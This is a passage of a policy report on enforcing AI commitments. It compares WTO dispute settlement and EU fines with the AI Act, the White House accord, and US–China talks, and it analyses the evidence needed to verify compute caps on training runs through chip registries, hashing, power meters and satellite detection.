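WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. She accepts in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) that an appealed ruling "goes into the void". The newspaper counts 55 new cases since the breakdown. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that in the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves.

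Governments still use the panels, but much less than before. Brazil's latest complaint is the 646th that members have filed since 1995. If 55 of those came after 2019, members filed about 24 a year in the first 25 years and about eight a year since. Some governments have presumably decided that a ruling they cannot enforce does not justify the legal fees. Others may now prefer to bargain directly or raise their own tariffs.

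Some WTO members have restored appeals among themselves. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) took effect on 30 April 2020, with the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and Australia among its first participants, according to the European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020). It uses Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets two governments agree to binding arbitration. Participants agree in advance to send any appeal between them to three arbitrators instead of the empty Appellate Body. The arbitrators' award needs no vote, and the normal rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it. If neither side appeals, WTO members adopt the panel report by reverse consensus as before.

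By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had decided only two appeals in six years. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The promise matters even when nobody appeals, because a government that has made it cannot block a ruling won by another participant. But more than 100 WTO members, including the United States, have not joined. Okonjo-Iweala was still urging Indonesia to do so in autumn 2026.

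Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to retaliate without WTO permission if another government appeals a ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases, and refuses arbitration. The EU would have to defend this as a countermeasure under general international law, and the other government would reply that WTO members have promised not to retaliate on their own authority.

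### The hundredth refusal

At almost every regular meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, a large group of members proposes to start filling the empty seats on the Appellate Body, and the United States refuses. It refused for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). By 24 November it had refused 102 times, and the proposal had 132 sponsors.

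Talks on a replacement have made little progress. Ministers agreed in June 2022 to restore a fully working system by 2024, but missed the deadline. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), there has been no reported movement on any part of dispute settlement since December 2024. Positions have come closer only on helping developing countries to use the system. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, produced no meaningful result on reform in March 2026, and neither did a meeting of the WTO's General Council in October (McLoone, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, 2026).

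In September members decided that they first needed to relearn the system's history, because so many of the people involved were new or had forgotten it. An information session on 27 October covered alternatives to litigation and making panel reports final. Abolishing appeals would stop a losing government from suspending a ruling by appealing it, and would meet the American objection to the Appellate Body. But members would then have no way to correct a bad panel ruling, and the EU argued that the Inflation Reduction Act case showed why they need a review. Any such change requires the agreement of every member.

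Members have disagreed even about how to discuss reform. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) reports that the United States objected at the October meeting to the chair's attempt to summarise what members had said. Governments hope to agree on something at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

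## Fines on companies and states, and the weaker powers in present AI agreements

A government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. Governments cannot block rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (EU) this way, and the Court can fine those that ignore its rulings. The EU can also fine private companies, including, since August 2026, developers of general-purpose AI models. Other international arrangements on AI rely on reports, talks and voluntary promises.

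### How the EU fines its own members

Fining an EU member state normally takes two court cases. In the first, the European Commission, the EU's executive, accuses the state of breaking EU law, and the Court declares that it has. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can bring a second case under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court can order the state to pay a lump sum, a daily penalty until it complies, or both. One case is enough when a state has not reported the measures that put an EU directive into its own law.

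The Commission uses a formula to propose the daily penalty:

daily penalty = base rate × seriousness × duration × n

The base rate is roughly €3,000. Seriousness is scored from 1 to 20 and duration from 1 to 3, and *n* reflects the size of the country's economy and population. If *n* is 0.5, a breach that scores 10 for seriousness and 2 for duration costs €30,000 a day (3,000 × 10 × 2 × 0.5). In these two-stage cases, the Court can choose a different amount.

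In December 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Hungary was breaking EU asylum law, including by sending migrants back across the Serbian border without a proper procedure. Hungary left most of the rules in place, so the European Commission went back to court and asked for a penalty of about €16,000 a day. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, because it considered the refusal deliberate and exceptionally serious.

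Hungary missed the deadline to pay the €200 million lump sum, so in September 2024 the Commission announced that it would deduct the money from EU funds due to the country. Few international bodies could collect a fine this way, because few make large enough payments to their members.

But Viktor Orbán's government stayed in breach and let the penalties mount into 2025 rather than change asylum rules that were central to its politics. The first Article 260 fine was much smaller and worked better. In July 2000 the Court ordered Greece to pay €20,000 a day over a waste dump in Crete. No Greek government had built its reputation on keeping the dump open, and Greece closed it within a year.

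### The EU's powers over AI developers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amending law that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not this power.

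The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can also add smaller models to the category. Training above the threshold is legal, but the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

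The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under Article 101, the higher of the two applies, and the Commission can fine a developer only for acting intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for giving false information or refusing access.

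For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Losing the European market could cost much more than the fine. If the EU provides a fifth of the larger company's revenue, exclusion would cost it €4 billion in sales a year.

A company can also leave the EU market, which limits what the EU can make it do. Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep its next model for text and images out of the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. If the Commission objected to a model, a developer that expected to gain far more than €4 billion a year from it could still sell it outside the EU.

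### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to a July report by Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative before the requests. He concludes from them that the Office now expects developers to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

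The Act's newest ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December. Companies that break it can be fined up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta the same day, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

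By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used the AI Act to fine a model developer, force an evaluation or restrict a model's sale. Four months is too short to judge the Commission's enforcement, since EU competition cases against technology companies often take years.

### Why direct fines work inside the EU

EU members agreed by treaty that EU regulations would apply directly to companies, without a new national law each time. They also agreed that their own authorities would collect the Commission's fines from companies, much as they enforce court judgments. A developer outside the EU that offers a model with systemic risk there must appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission has someone to contact.

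The courts can also protect companies from the Commission's mistakes, which makes its powers easier to accept. In 2022 a court annulled a €1.06 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on Intel in 2009. Google challenged a €2.42 billion competition fine imposed in 2017, but finally lost in 2024.

Outside the EU, treaties normally bind states, not companies. If a developer broke a treaty limit, the treaty body would have to ask the developer's government to act, and that government might own the project or depend on it. No international court could hear a case against an American or Chinese developer for breaking a safety promise, and no single authority could shut the developer out of the world market.

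States could still give an international body power over companies through contracts, the second source of authority that Röben identifies. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the deep ocean floor, can fine its contractors because they accept its rules in exchange for mining rights. To gain similar power, an AI body would have to offer developers something they wanted as much as contractors want those rights.

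The EU's powers also have limits. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and it largely excludes models that foreign developers never offer in Europe. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang writes that the Act has not yet influenced other countries' laws the way the EU's data protection rules did.

### What other arrangements can do about a breach

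| Arrangement | Start | Who makes the commitment | Strongest response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened for signature in September 2024 | States that ratify it | Discussion and recommendations at a conference of the parties |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Nobody | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed in July 2025 | Nobody yet | None yet |
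| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | The two governments | A complaint to the other side |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six American companies | Publicity and political pressure |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect after five ratifications, and non-European countries can also join. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report what it has done to comply. The parties meet regularly to discuss the convention, and they settle disputes by negotiation. The convention provides for no inspectors or fines, and each government decides how to apply the principles to private companies. It also exempts national security and most research and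 development, so it would rarely cover a training run.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can rule on whether anyone has broken a commitment. The panel's 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American opposition, summarise research on AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policy. The panel could still help governments agree on which risks to regulate. Governments, companies and campaigners discuss policy in the Dialogue, whose first two meetings the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

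China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. Huang argued a year later that it should be a treaty body with authority to set safety standards and monitor compliance. Members would start with a general treaty and add stricter protocols as they reached agreement. He would limit it to civilian AI and add a fund to help poorer countries get the technology. The organisation could withhold this help as a penalty, but the countries with the most advanced AI would have little to lose because they would be paying into the fund.

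### Talks between the United States and China

The White House announced a US–China dialogue on AI on 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. It calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

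Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the next round that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share ways of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither government can cite wording that the other has broken.

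An incident channel still lets a government that suspects the other side's AI system of attacking its networks ask before it retaliates, which reduces the chance of punishing the wrong party. But the channel depends on honest answers, and the published statements include no penalty for not answering.

The United States already has a strong penalty available. On 16 November it restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China could not get these controls lifted by keeping a safety commitment, because they are not a response to a broken one. They therefore give China no incentive to comply.

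### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists its four parts: each company would monitor what its models can do, create an internal team to do this, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams doing the checks.

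The wording commits the companies to very little, since they only "believe" that each company "should" adopt these controls. By law, agreements between companies and the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A former official of that committee writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer word "will" only where they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

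On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for steps in the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for the board committee to meet and review compliance by that same January date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding.

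The dates are an improvement, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not settle what the auditor may see or publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would gain from accreditation rules, but the concern is reasonable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

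The government cannot penalize a company under the accord for missing a deadline. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but its stated task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead. The Federal Trade Commission might still act against a company that announced an audit and never held one, since American consumer law forbids deceptive claims. Such a case would be much harder to bring if the company had said only that it believed it should do something.

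### First step or substitute?

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that governments can agree on them quickly and make them binding later. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, would prefer a treaty but think the world cannot wait for one. They point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when the UN adopted it in 1948. But the two treaties that turned it into binding law took effect 28 years later, in 1976, which would be a long wait for rules on AI.

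The literature review *International AI Institutions* cites the Asilomar guidelines on genetic engineering as one of the more successful cases of voluntary rules. Scientists agreed on them in 1975, and the next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its research grants. If the White House accord produces trained auditors and agreed tests, Congress will be able to build on them in a later law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force.

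Critics fear that a voluntary accord lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

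Recent American history supports both sides. In July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary promises from AI companies that were more detailed than the new ones. A binding rule followed that October, when Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Companies may not follow voluntary rules that carry no penalties. The chemical industry set up a safety programme called Responsible Care in the 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American members had reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Members could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

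To show that the accord is delaying a law, critics would also have to show that a law was likely without it, which seems doubtful under this administration. Their argument would be stronger if Congress were close to passing a law and the companies used the accord to stop it.

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary rules such as the accord are more credible when backed by law. The EU has tried this with its code of practice for general-purpose models. A developer can sign the code or show in another way that it meets the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but it still has to obey the Act.

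## What evidence could prove a breach of a compute or training-run commitment

The EU starts from developers' own figures when it applies the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Rival governments would trust each other less than the EU trusts developers. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, for example, each would want evidence that did not depend on the other's word.

How much evidence inspectors need depends on what a state has promised. It could promise to declare its AI chips and the buildings that hold them, to declare every training run above a threshold, or to keep every run below a cap. If inspectors find a hall full of undeclared chips, that proves a breach of the first promise, whatever the chips were doing. To prove that a run went undeclared, they must also show that the chips were training a model and that the run was above the threshold. Proving that a run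 broke a cap can require an even more precise measurement. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP, for example, inspectors may need to distinguish a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from one of 0.9 × 10^25.

### Where the proposals set the limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI or verifying such limits. Four of the proposals specify a cap. The last column of the table is based on the same assumption as the opening section, that an H100 runs at 40 percent of its full speed.

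| Cap on a training run | Size at which licensing or monitoring starts | H100s needed to reach the cap in about ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | None given | 1,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP (two proposals) | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 |

The proposal with the lowest cap would also forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model and would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. The two with the highest cap would also limit how fast a group of chips may compute, one to 10^19 operations a second (about 10,000 H100s at full speed) and the other to 10^20 (about 100,000).

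Several companies have already trained models that a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would forbid. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 500 times the 10^24 cap, 50 times the 10^25 cap and half the 10^27 cap. By the middle of that year, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. It has also estimated that the compute used in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold each year, and at that rate they would have passed 10^27 FLOP during 2026.

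Most developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch often estimates it from the number of chips, the length of the run or the size of the model. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they can show that a run was 50 times over a cap, but not that it was 20 percent over.

### Checking the chips that inspectors know about

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones.

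The idea of checking training records comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training changes a model's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps. In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights, and the developer keeps a record of the data and settings it used. An inspector can then choose a stretch of the recorded training, rerun it and check whether the result matches the saved fingerprint. Rerunning a small sample takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run.

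A matching record shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing the declared work with the total the chips could have done, much as nuclear inspectors calculate material unaccounted for. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for 7 million, the other 200,000 could supply about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 3 percent of a 10^25 cap, but four months of similar gaps would be enough to exceed a cap of 10^24.

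Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call rerunning declared work "a tall order" because it needs a data centre where the inspecting country can be confident that the results are genuine and the inspected country can be confident that nobody will steal its model. They see more promise in limiting the flow of data between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so slow connections between groups could allow ordinary use while making a large joint training run impractical. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to read any code.

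Other methods record what goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable between the chips and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, the device would compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator could watch the same line to confirm that nothing else left. Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the original data in a secure facility that checks the data without showing them to the inspector.

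The chance of catching false records this way is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where *p* is the share of records that are false and *k* is the number checked. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are in total. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not a working device, though they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Their device also watches the exits and not the chips. It would make it hard to send the results of undeclared work out through the cables, but would not directly prevent the work, and someone would still have to guard the building.

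Power meters are simpler, but they give weaker evidence of how much computing took place. Different types of calculation use different amounts of electricity per operation, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on the Nvidia A100, an older chip. In the worst case, even an inspector who had confirmed the chip's declared mode could not use a meter to rule out hidden work equal to everything the chip could have done in that mode. Rerunning the declared work, under several favourable assumptions, reduced the amount that could be hidden to about 6 percent of that total. One assumption is that inspectors can observe the chip's clock speed, which they have no ready way to do. Even 6 percent of the peak capacity of 10,000 H100s over a month would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is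 above the lowest proposed cap. Nobody has yet tested the method on a whole data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect this task to be manageable, because inspectors who remain unsure could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. This is technically sound, but a government that has let inspectors in may still refuse to close a data centre that its companies or army depend on.

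### Following new chips from the factory

Chips are easier to track than computations because they are objects that a registry can list. Under the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, the registry would record each chip's manufacture, testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored data centre. Few companies would have to take part. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

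Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. In future, inspectors might locate chips remotely by timing their replies to signals from servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key. A government that extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so this method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

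The registry would have gaps. China makes its own AI chips, and a system built around TSMC would miss them unless China's factories joined. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of the registry. They argue that, in the worst case, governments could stop production at the few factories that matter. This may be technically possible, but it would also halt the legal chip trade, so a threat to do so over a few missing shipments would be hard to believe.

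### Finding hidden facilities

A registry of new chips would not show where all the existing ones are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small companies and some unknown. Epoch had identified specific facilities for just 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

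Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But if those chips were as powerful as H100s, a tenth of them could reach even the highest proposed cap within ten months.

Satellite images can reveal the largest data centres. A facility with the computing performance of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four that were smaller. Small facilities look like ordinary commercial buildings and leave fewer traces in permits and company documents. Electricity records can help narrow the search,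 but the power company has to provide them, and many factories and cryptocurrency mines run day and night like data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. They caution that this figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment, and that they cannot rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They do not consider legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

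These limits on satellite detection matter most for the lower caps. A developer trying to pass 10^25 FLOP quickly would need a visible building, but one that could take ten months could break either of the lower caps with far too few chips for satellites to detect reliably. Satellites can therefore help enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but enforcing a cap of 10^24 would depend almost entirely on the chip registry and on people who know about the site.

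### Which methods exist

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups verification methods into six "layers". It is based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, but it is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
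|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Some versions are common, but a capable government might defeat them |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Whether the declared work explains what the chips did | Needs better sensors and a trusted place to rerun work |
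| Whistleblower programmes | Undeclared chips, secret runs or false records | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | The same | Already exists, but other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues say that the six layers of verification are largely independent and that each could eventually verify compliance on its own. The three technical layers have different weaknesses, but all rely on equipment that both countries trust. The other three could all fail if very few people know about a violation and none of them talks. The six layers may therefore offer less protection than six fully independent layers would.

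A violator would choose whichever route carries the lowest risk of detection. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a secret run in a declared data centre but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the violator will build a hidden one, and raising the detection rate at declared sites to 99 percent would achieve nothing.

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they reviewed still need years of research. They are more hopeful about inspections, since people with enough access can stand in for some of the missing technology. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, chip counts and whistleblowers, with the more automatic methods added later.

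### From a suspicious signal to a finding

A method that works well on one building can produce many false alarms when applied to thousands. According to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, a level that can power about 100 H100s. If ten of 20,000 such sites held undeclared AI chips, a test that flagged nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would produce nine real cases and about 200 false ones. Fewer than one in twenty flagged sites would be in breach. If ten of 1,000 large sites were in breach, the same test would produce nine real cases and about ten false ones.

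A satellite image or a strange power reading is a reason to ask questions and request an inspection, but a finding of breach should rest on what inspectors confirm on site. Serial numbers missing from the registry would be strong evidence, as would a saved fingerprint that no declared training record can explain. A whistleblower's account or an intelligence report could tell inspectors where to look, as documents from Israel did in Iran.

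Evidence of computation does not last unless someone records it. Uranium particles can remain in a building for decades, but a chip shows no sign of what it calculated last year, and somebody may have moved or deleted the finished model's files. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore have operators store the original data for as long as the agreement required. The agreement could then treat a missing record as a violation in itself, though it would need an exception for accidents such as a fire or a failed disk. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate the same way, following nuclear practice.

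Parties can also disagree about what counts as a training run. A company might train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, release it, and later use another 4 × 10^24 to improve it. Neither stage alone exceeds a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but together they use 1.2 × 10^25. It may also be unclear whether to count failed experiments, or the compute used when one model produces training data for another. If the treaty does not say which operations count, inspectors could measure everything correctly and still be unable to tell whether anyone broke the cap.

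Inspectors may also know that a breach took place without knowing who is responsible. For example, a company in one country might rent chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. The provider knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but may not know what the customer ran on them. If the customer also rents from other providers, each may see only part of the run. The customer may have knowingly broken a rule, and the provider may have failed to check who the customer was.

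International law does not automatically hold a state responsible for what a private company does. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the state directed or controlled it, which is hard to prove from outside. A treaty could avoid this problem by making each state responsible for the chips on its territory and for the companies based there. Malaysia would then have to explain the undeclared run, and the customer's home country would have to investigate the customer. Evidence of the run would show that it escaped both governments' controls, which is a less serious accusation than ordering it but much easier to support.

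### More assurance, fewer secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to prove a breach may also see things unrelated to it. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks this could prevent an agreement. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare and monitor every training run above a set size. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might want to know how many chips a company has, how it connects them and how busy they are. A rival could use the same information to work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which data centres do military work.

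Daley argues that fear of spying and demands for stricter checks reinforce each other. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors see. The missing information leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents of the treaty at home use to demand stricter checks. Those checks need more access, so the fear of spying grows. Better technology may not help, because software that can detect a secret training run in a set of records can also reveal a company's research schedule. Governments also have to consider what a rival might learn from stored data ten years later.

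His main historical example is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt and how much spying a government could accept, rather than scientific calculations. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

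Recent proposals for AI show the same conflict. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing inspectors alongside staff at AI companies and data centres, where they could examine research projects and question employees. This would make a secret training run at an inspected company very difficult, and it needs little new technology. But it could give a rival country's inspectors a close view of some of the world's most valuable research.

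Some methods let inspectors verify compliance while exposing fewer secrets. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed would give the inspector hashes instead of content, and let the operator see everything the inspector receives. This comes close to what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that inspectors can learn whether a country is complying without learning its secrets, and the country can confirm that they learned nothing else. Daley considers it unproven that such a system would hold up against a determined government. Even if it did, the accused country might dispute a simple yes-or-no result from a sealed facility, so a second facility might have to repeat the check.

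A 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles is a more hopeful example from arms control than 1963. Under the treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They only had to check whether vehicles leaving the factory could be carrying a banned missile, which they could do from the gate without touring the production line. Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to accept inspections mattered too, which fits Daley's view that politics decides how much checking is enough.

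Daley is convincing about the conflict, but he describes how the cycle could work without measuring how often it happens, so he does not show that better monitoring usually makes agreement harder. How much a check exposes also depends on the commitment. Counting chips in a declared building reveals the size of a country's computing stock, much of which outsiders can already estimate. Checking the size of a training run may require access to the data, the code and the model. Governments would therefore probably accept a promise to declare chips more readily than a cap on training, even if the cap mattered more for safety.

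Daley wants American and Chinese experts to test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. The American think tank IFP similarly recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Joint tests would give both governments agreed error rates, so opponents of a treaty would find it harder to exaggerate the chance of cheating.

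### How chips differ from nuclear material

AI chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Small measurement errors at a large plutonium plant can hide the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs, but chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a count can be exact. Seals and cameras would work for chips as they do for nuclear fuel.

Inspectors would find it harder to measure what a chip does than to account for uranium. Highly enriched uranium is dangerous in itself, while the same chip can run a weather forecast one week and a forbidden training run the next. A state also uses up uranium when it makes a bomb, so inspectors may notice that some is missing. Chips can still be in place after a secret training run, so counting them may not reveal it.

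Chips also have far more legitimate uses than nuclear material, and Cankaya and colleagues describe computing power as much more "dual-use." Few civilian activities need highly enriched uranium, so an undeclared stock of it is alarming in itself. Companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business, so an undeclared chip would be suspicious only if a treaty required the owner to declare it. Strict declaration rules would therefore make evidence much clearer, but they would also burden thousands of companies that have no interest in training dangerous models.

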